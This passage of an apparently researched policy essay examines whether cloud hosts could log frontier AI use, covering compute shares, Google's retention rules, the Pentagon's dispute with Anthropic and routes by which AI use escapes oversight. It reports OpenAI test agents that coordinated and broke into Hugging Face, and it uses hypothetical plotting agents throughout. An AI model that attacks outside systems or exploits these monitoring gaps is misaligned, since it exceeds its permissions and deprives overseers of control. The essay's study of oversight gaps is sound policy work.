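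The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the court relied on two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and the company had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The court did not require proof of bad intent. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and might push updates.

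In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

A host that switched off a model because the military wouldn't log its use could face the same charge of unreliability. Requiring logs is a milder demand than Anthropic's because it forbids no operation, but cutting off service to enforce it could still interrupt one. The hosts are also much harder to replace than Anthropic was. Amazon has run a classified cloud for the CIA since 2014, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. This gives them more bargaining power than a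 model developer has, but they also risk losing more revenue if they use it.

The Pentagon may also want its models to refuse less. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes a contract document in which the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected this wording in a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whichever account is right, someone at the Pentagon wrote the request and would not welcome a service that stops when a log entry is missing.

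### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up their right to refuse in an earlier government contract. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, they provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders* (Davies and Abraham, Guardian, 29 October 2025) described two unusual demands. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) notes that the Guardian relied on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and on people familiar with the negotiations.

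The first demand was that the companies could not restrict how Israel used their products, reportedly even if the use broke their standard terms of service. The second covered cases where a foreign court ordered Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbade them to tell Israel. The company would then send Israel a payment whose amount identified the court's country by its telephone code. According to The Wire, the payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 for Italy, whose code is 39.

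Both companies denied evading any legal obligation. Amazon also told the Guardian that it cannot see into its customers' workloads. Google has long said that its ordinary terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. That is hard to reconcile with the first demand unless the contract overrides any conflicting terms. Neither company has published the contract. The leaked documents are fairly strong evidence of what Israel demanded, but weaker evidence of how the companies would behave in a dispute.

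If the contract contains the first demand, as reported, a logging condition would breach it. Amazon and Google could not then refuse unlogged Israeli queries without renegotiating, and they could not have disabled some of an Israeli military unit's services, as Microsoft did in 2025. The second demand would complicate any log with an outside reader, because Israel wanted to be told whenever someone else obtained its data, even when a court had ordered secrecy. A government that bargained for such a warning is unlikely to let an independent auditor read its prompts.

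### Google's rules for Google's models

Google logs its rivals' strongest models more thoroughly than most of its own. Google Cloud has three sets of terms, and much depends on whether a customer accepted the standard online terms or signed a master agreement, the separate contract that large organisations usually negotiate.

| | Most Google models | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Listed Anthropic and OpenAI models |
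|---|---|---|---|
| What Google logs | Prompts, if a classifier flags suspicious activity | Google may log prompts and answers | All prompts and answers |
| For how long | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Where | The customer's chosen region | Inside the customer's own environment | The customer's chosen region |
| What Google's staff may read | Flagged prompts | Flagged prompts, from customers on online terms only | Flagged prompts |
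| Customers with a master agreement | Exempt by default | Google may log them, but no human reviews the logs | Logged, unless the developer approves an exemption |

If a ministry with a master agreement uses the ordinary version of Gemini 4 Argon, which is not on either of the stricter lists, Google by default keeps none of the ministry's prompts for abuse monitoring, even if a classifier flags them. If an official there asks OpenAI's GPT Luna the same question on the same platform, Google logs the question and the answer, so an official who wanted to avoid being logged would choose Gemini.

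Google doesn't explain the difference. It had little choice with Anthropic's Covered Models, because Anthropic requires retention for them. That can't be the reason for the OpenAI models, though, since Amazon logs those more lightly. Google may be more confident in safeguards it built itself. It also has a commercial reason to keep its own models free of a condition that many customers dislike.

Under the rule for the Cyber Permissive variant, Google can log the exchanges but keeps the logs in the customer's environment. Its software may also break the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make it possible to spot similar prompts without comparing whole conversations. For customers with master agreements, no human reviews the logs, and Google says this arrangement meets its zero data retention standard. A host can therefore create a record even for customers who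 have bought the strictest privacy terms. But because the customer holds the record, it has the same weakness against a minister as Anthropic's customer-held logs.

Hosts' use of their own models is harder to monitor. When a Google employee queries Gemini on a Google machine, no second company can notice misconduct. Amazon has the same problem with its Nova models, and Microsoft with its MAI models. Each host could publish the root of an internal usage log for an outside witness to sign, which would at least stop it from rewriting old entries. But the host would have to do this voluntarily, or a law would have to require it.

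### Records of the hosts' own staff

The hosts keep some records of what their employees do, but these concern customers' data. When Google staff open a customer's content, its Access Transparency log records the time, the reason, and the staff member's employer and job category, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*. A companion product, Access Approval, lets the customer approve or refuse the access beforehand, and Microsoft sells a similar approval step called Customer Lockbox. Amazon relies more on design. It built the hardware behind its main rented machines so that its staff cannot log in to them, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gap in that claim.

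According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, Access Transparency logs omit access that the law forbids Google to disclose, access that isn't aimed at customer data, and access by Google's standard automated systems, whose code has to pass a review by several people. If the customer gave a Google employee permission, the access is recorded in a different log, and only if the customer has turned that log on.

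Access Transparency entries go to the customer, which works badly when the customer is the suspect. Google promises these entries for the logs it keeps of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so if a Google reviewer opened a ministry's flagged prompts, the ministry could presumably read the entry and learn that someone was looking. A court could order Google to keep the review secret, and Google would then omit the entry. Israel's coded payments were reportedly meant to get around this kind of secrecy.

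None of these records shows what a host's staff ask a model. If an Amazon engineer with the right permissions ran a copy of Claude outside the service that customers use, a log of access to customer data wouldn't record it, because the engineer wouldn't have accessed any. Anthropic can't enter the accounts where Bedrock runs Claude, so it would have to rely on Amazon's internal security records to find out.

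### Counting the exemptions

Supporters of a logging condition could reply that exemptions are tolerable if the host logs them too. The host would have to record each exemption in a public append-only log before granting it, listing the date, the model, the type of customer, the person who approved it and an expiry date. On Bedrock, the software could block `none` from being added to an account's allowed modes until the log returned a receipt. The public could then see how many customers had been exempted without seeing their prompts.

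A public count would show whether exemptions were becoming the norm. If Google reported 200 exempt projects in January and 5,000 in December, journalists and legislators would have good reason to ask why. Part of the count could be checked, because developers approve zero data retention for their own models on Google's platform. A mismatch between OpenAI's list of approved projects and Google's would mean one of them was wrong.

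The number of exempt accounts would be a much weaker guide to how much use was exempt. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon has made Gemini available to 3 million personnel, and a host might well count their portal as a single account. In a hypothetical example, a host has 999 exempt accounts for law firms and banks that each send 2,000 queries a day, and one for a military portal whose 3 million users each send two. The portal would be one account in 1,000 but would send about three-quarters of the exempt queries, so the host would have to publish the volume of exempt use as well. An exempt agency could also let other offices use its account, which would increase exempt use without changing the number of accounts.

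The United States already publishes counts of secret government activity, but the counts are less precise for more sensitive activity. The federal courts' annual report on criminal wiretaps breaks the orders down by jurisdiction and type of offence. For national security orders, Congress in 2015 let companies report only ranges, such as 0 to 499, so a company that received one order can look the same as one that received 400. Twitter sued to publish exact figures and lost. A count of exempt AI accounts that included intelligence agencies would probably be published in similar ranges, and the government might argue that even the existence of some accounts was classified.

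A count of exemptions would miss some unlogged use because that use doesn't formally need one. Google customers with master agreements don't have to apply to avoid logging on most Gemini models, since no logging is the default. Customers can also use Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock without their text being kept, and they need no exemption to do so. An accurate count would have to subtract logged use from total use, which would also show how little the rule covered.

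Governments might agree to record their usage if outsiders could not read the logs. An air-gapped network could keep a Merkle-tree log of every query and release only the root each day. The root is only 64 characters, so a clerk could copy it by hand and give it to a court or a congressional committee. It would reveal nothing about the prompts. The number of entries would reveal how busy the network was, but the software could hide that by adding dummy entries. Years later, a judge with the right clearance could open the log and check that nobody had altered a day's entries since that day's root was released. The judge would still have to trust that the software had recorded every query, and the department under investigation, or a host that depends on its contracts, would have been running that software.

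## How much frontier use never reaches a host that can see the queries?

Most frontier use never reaches a host that can see the queries, though only rough estimates exist. At the end of 2025, about 8% of the computing devoted to the models of five leading American developers ran in services where a separate cloud company could read the prompts. The figure is about 18% if Google counts as a host for its own Gemini models. The rest went to training and research, the developers' own use of their models, and customers who bought directly from the developer.

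These percentages build on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing through satellite images, permits and company filings. It counts computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match a given speed. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX bought.

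| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who mainly owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

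The five central estimates add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents. They probably leave out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts those at no more than about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or 436,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that maximum brings the total to 6.56 million. Claude queries sold through the clouds took roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing, or 119,000. The Microsoft and Claude figures together come to 555,000, or 8% of the total. Epoch AI's central figures for Google imply about 600,000 more for Gemini sold through Google Cloud, which raises the share to 18%.

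The ranges are wide, and the Azure figure is a high estimate. Computing is a poor measure of queries, since a training run can occupy thousands of chips for months without answering any. Hosts see a larger share of customer queries than of computing.

### Who owns the machines

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They account for 48% of the computing in the table, so about half of frontier computing runs on machines that a separate company could in principle switch off. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use machines that they or their parent companies own.

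Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But Meta has no cloud division, and Google uses about half of its AI computing outside its cloud business. Many of these chips therefore have no outside customer whom the owner could refuse to serve.

The largest individual sites follow the same pattern. The first five rows below are the largest sites Epoch AI tracked on 30 November 2026, ranked by how much power their computers can draw.

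| Site | Power | Owner | Main known user | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, perhaps with tenants | Developer-owned |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic | Rented cluster |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI | Rented cluster |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta | Developer-owned |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | Microsoft | Microsoft and OpenAI | Host-owned, partly rented |
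| Colossus 1, Memphis | Outside the top five | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | Rented from a rival developer |

Meta and SpaceXAI own 43% of the power capacity at the five largest sites. The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, lists New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, unchanged from September. Google probably owns more AI computing than any other company, but it has no site in the top five because it spreads its chips over many places.

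SpaceXAI also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. By June 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. The contract is worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Anthropic's November IPO prospectus, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

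That is far too much money for Colossus 1 alone. The site had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s in February 2025. At $2 an hour each, close to what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, they would cost about $290 million a month. Even if Colossus 1 has grown and prices have risen, SpaceXAI is probably renting machines to Anthropic elsewhere too, possibly in Colossus 2. SpaceXAI could ask Anthropic to log its use of those machines, but no host could ask the same of SpaceXAI for its own use of Grok.

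Anthropic's other contracts also extend well beyond the three big hosts. Tom's Hardware calculates that the named deals total between $782 billion and $807 billion.

| Supplier | Amount | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | At least $269 billion together | Cloud computing |
| Google and other suppliers of Google's chips | $125–150 billion, estimated | Computing on Google's chips, from 2028 |
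| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Leased equipment using Google's chips |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia chips |
| Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI chips | Up to about $86 billion | Nvidia chips |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | AMD's own chips |

The firm commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up about a third of the total. If Google supplied everything in the second row, the three would have about half. These shares are approximate because some of the amounts are minimums and others are caps, and a later version of the prospectus put all spending commitments at $895.4 billion. A logging condition imposed only by these three companies might not cover half of the computing Anthropic has arranged for the next decade.

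The Broadcom leases and the AMD purchases could bring Anthropic closer to being its own host. Broadcom is a chip company that helps Google make its processors, and Anthropic is leasing equipment from it rather than buying a cloud service. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists data-centre rental, equipment leases and energy bills among Anthropic's costs. A company that leases the chips, rents the building and pays for the electricity may have no cloud operator overseeing its use. In November 2025 Anthropic also announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company. How much Fluidstack could see or refuse at those sites depends on who runs the machines, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

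OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it too has reportedly considered investing in its own machines. Meta, by contrast, has started renting. By the end of 2025 it had agreed to buy computing capacity from Google, CoreWeave, Nebius and reportedly Oracle, although Epoch AI thinks little of that capacity was running by then. Epoch AI's central estimate for Meta's rented machines is 91,000 H100-equivalents, about 9% of what Meta's AI lab used.

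### What the owner of a rented cluster can see

Owning a data centre does not let a host read what happens inside the machines. Claude in Foundry runs on Nvidia hardware in Microsoft's data centres, but Microsoft says Anthropic guarantees the service's reliability, so Microsoft has little operational need to inspect what the machines are processing.

On a rented cluster, the host usually sees only power draw, network traffic and bills, because the developer loads its own software, including the scheduler that assigns jobs to chips. When an employee sends a prompt, it arrives encrypted, and only the developer's software has the key. The host's network equipment can record the message's size, timing, and sending and receiving addresses, but cannot read the text.

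Many prompts never leave the cluster. An AI agent can run on one machine and send prompts to a model on another in the same cluster, thousands of times an hour. The host's outer network then carries only what the agent fetches from outside or reports to its user.

A host also can't tell from how busy its machines are whether they are serving customers or running research. Anthropic describes its computing as a single shared resource for all its work, so the same chips may answer customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night. Epoch AI points out that in a managed model service, by contrast, the developer may be unable to switch the host's machines to research.

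A host can learn even less about usage from bills than from the power meter. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the machines, so a thousand extra agents running overnight would add nothing to the bill if usage stayed within that minimum.

A contract could entitle the host to the scheduler's records, showing when each job started and stopped, how many chips it used and which team launched it. The host could then compare the jobs with its own measurements of machine time. It would also learn much about the developer's research plans, so an independent auditor might have to hold the records instead. But the developer would still label the jobs, and could mislabel a secret project.

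Technical control over the model itself would go further. It could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the finished model's weights and gives the key to a service that it does not control, run by the host or an independent body.
2. Before a machine can use the model, its hardware proves which program it has loaded.
3. The service releases the key only to an approved program, one that holds back each answer until an outside log has confirmed the entry.
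4. A machine running any other program has a file that it can't read.

This would let the host refuse unlogged use without reading any prompts. But it works much better for finished models than for new ones. At the end of a training run, the weights are unencrypted on research machines, and researchers then spend weeks altering and testing them with software that they rewrite daily. A developer could give up some flexibility and split its machines into a locked pool for finished models and an open pool for research, but a researcher with the right access could keep a copy of the weights in the open pool. Unlogged use would be hardest to prevent for unreleased models, which are the ones a small group inside the company might have to itself.

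### What developers run for themselves

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best available breakdown of a developer's computing, though it groups internal use with training and research. Tom's Hardware calculated the shares for the first half of 2026.

| Use of Anthropic's computing, January–June 2026 | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
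| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| Total | $8.95 billion | 100% |

OpenAI divides its computing more evenly. Epoch AI estimates that about half went to research and development in 2025 and half to answering users, with a larger research share in 2024. Half of OpenAI's fleet was about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. This makes hidden use harder to spot, because an extra job stands out less among thousands of changing experiments than beside one very large training run.

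Neither company has published how much of its research computing goes to running finished models for its own staff, but internal use appears to be heavy. Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on one of its internal platforms. The company has about 5,300 employees, and Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

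If all 30,000 agents wrote continuously at 50 tokens a second, the rate assumed for the plotting agents in earlier examples, they would produce 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 130 billion a day. That equals 130 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

At the invented speed used earlier, 1,000 tokens a second per chip, the same agents would need only 1,500 chips, about 0.13% of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025. That speed is generous for a large model, and agents also spend time reading long prompts, so the true number could be ten times higher, which would still be only 1.3%. A host monitoring electricity and machine time could therefore miss an internal service that produces more text than many public ones.

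A plot would be even smaller. A thousand more agents would raise activity on that platform by about 3%, which Anthropic might notice if it looked at who had launched them.

An incident at OpenAI shows who holds the record of internal use. In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

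Those numbers depend on records that OpenAI kept. It is somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had kept enough for others to reconstruct much of what the agents did. But METR and the other outside reviewers could examine only what OpenAI had recorded and agreed to show, and they came in after Hugging Face had reported a break-in. If the same agents had spent three days drafting plans for an executive, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

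### What customers buy directly

The three clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the prospectus. Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.3 billion, so about $7.8 billion of it came through the clouds and the remaining $8.5 billion or so came through other channels.

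The 48% is an upper limit on what hosts could read. It appears to include sales of the services that Anthropic runs itself on Amazon's and Microsoft's platforms, where the host ordinarily doesn't see the text. Anthropic has not published how much each kind of service earns.

Revenue also understates direct use, because people on free plans pay nothing and subscribers pay a fixed price however much they use the models. If cloud customers' queries cost Anthropic about as much per dollar of sales as other paying customers' queries, they accounted for 48% of the $2.38 billion spent answering paying customers, or $1.14 billion. That is 38% of the cost of answering all users, if free access cost the most that Tom's Hardware's figures allow, and 13% of Anthropic's total computing costs.

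The clouds' share of sales has grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated that sales through Anthropic's cloud partners came to roughly $1 billion in 2025, or 20–25% of the revenue from answering queries. It based this on a report that Anthropic had paid the partners $360 million in fees and on its own estimate that they keep 20% to 40% of what customers pay, which would put sales between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion.

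The prospectus supports the lower end of that range. Fees to Anthropic's sales partners, which include the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, or about 35% of the $7.8 billion in cloud sales. If the partners also kept 35% in 2025, $360 million in fees would mean about $1 billion in sales. The clouds' share has therefore roughly doubled since 2025, so a logging condition on managed services would cover more of Anthropic's customers now than it would have then.

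OpenAI has published no comparable figure. In 2025, about half of its own fleet, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents, answered users' queries. Adding the high estimate of 436,000 for Azure gives 1.3 million, so Microsoft ran at most a third of the computing that answered queries to OpenAI's models. The rest served ChatGPT, which has about a billion users, and customers who bought from OpenAI directly. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, so OpenAI's accounts will be less useful for estimating the size of that business. No estimate exists for OpenAI's newer sales through Amazon.

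Business customers mostly reach Gemini through Google Cloud, and consumers through Google's apps and search engine. In both cases Google runs the model and keeps whatever record exists, with no separate host involved. Meta and SpaceXAI also serve most of their users through their own products. There are no published figures for how much use of their models goes through other companies' clouds.

Buying directly can still leave a record. Anthropic already retained the prompts and answers of people on its Free, Pro and Max plans before the Covered Models rule. But no second company holds these customers' records or could refuse to run an unlogged query.

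### Smaller clouds, Chinese clouds and open-weight models

An ordinary customer who dislikes Amazon's logging can't move Claude to a small cloud company, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. Small clouds matter more as suppliers to model developers and as hosts for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Chips are not scarce at the scale a secret project would need. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. If the five largest owners still held 71%, nearly 6 million belonged to others, including smaller clouds, Chinese companies and SpaceXAI. The thousand plotting agents need about 50 chips at the assumed speed, or 500 if each chip runs at a tenth of that speed.

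American hosts and regulators have little say over Chinese clouds. China's sites are smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but that is still tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, far more than a small group would need. Epoch AI has so far estimated computing use only for American developers, so there is no matching figure for Chinese ones such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A Chinese cloud that runs a model for its customers can presumably read their queries, and its government may be able to demand the records, but neither has any duty to an American court or auditor.

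Use of open-weight models is the hardest to log. Someone who downloads one can run it on a rented machine, where the host sees only that the machine is busy, or on their own machines, where there is no host. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell open-weight models as managed services and could require a log there, but a customer who objected could download the same model and run it elsewhere. Nobody knows how much open-weight use there is, because one downloaded copy may answer a few questions or millions.

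In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed models in about four months and run it without a logging condition. The delay still matters if the fear is that a few people will have a capability nobody else has. A plotter with a downloaded model has no such advantage, because the officials trying to stop him can use the same model or a better one. The delay helps much less against a leader who wants to replace reluctant staff, since drafting orders and sorting files may not need the newest model.

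### Who could refuse each kind of use

| Kind of use | Estimated size | What a host sees | Who else could refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed model service, such as Claude on Bedrock | For Anthropic, below 48% of revenue in early 2026; for OpenAI on Azure, at most a third of the computing that answered queries in 2025 | Account, time, prompt and answer | The developer, by withholding the model |
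| Developer-run endpoint on a host's platform | No separate figure; for Anthropic, probably part of the 48% | Sign-in, billing and volume | The developer |
| Direct sales from rented machines | For Anthropic, about 52% of revenue, plus free use | Power, network traffic and machine time | The developer |
| Developer's internal use on rented machines | No figure; for Anthropic, part of the 66% or more that also covers training and research | Power, network traffic and machine time | The developer's own managers or board |
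| Developer-owned sites, such as Meta's Prometheus | Meta and SpaceXAI used about a quarter of the five developers' computing in 2025 | There is no host | A government by law; a chip maker, for future deliveries |
| A host's own models, such as Gemini on Google Cloud | About 0.6 million H100-equivalents for Gemini in Google Cloud in 2025 | Everything, but no second company is involved | A government by law |
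| Open-weight models on rented machines | No figure | Power, network traffic and machine time | Nobody, once the weights are public; another cloud can always rent out the machines |
| Open-weight models on the user's own machines | No figure | There is no host | Nobody |
| Models on Chinese clouds | No figure | Depends on the service; the operator of a managed one can read the text | The Chinese government, or the model's developer if the weights are private |
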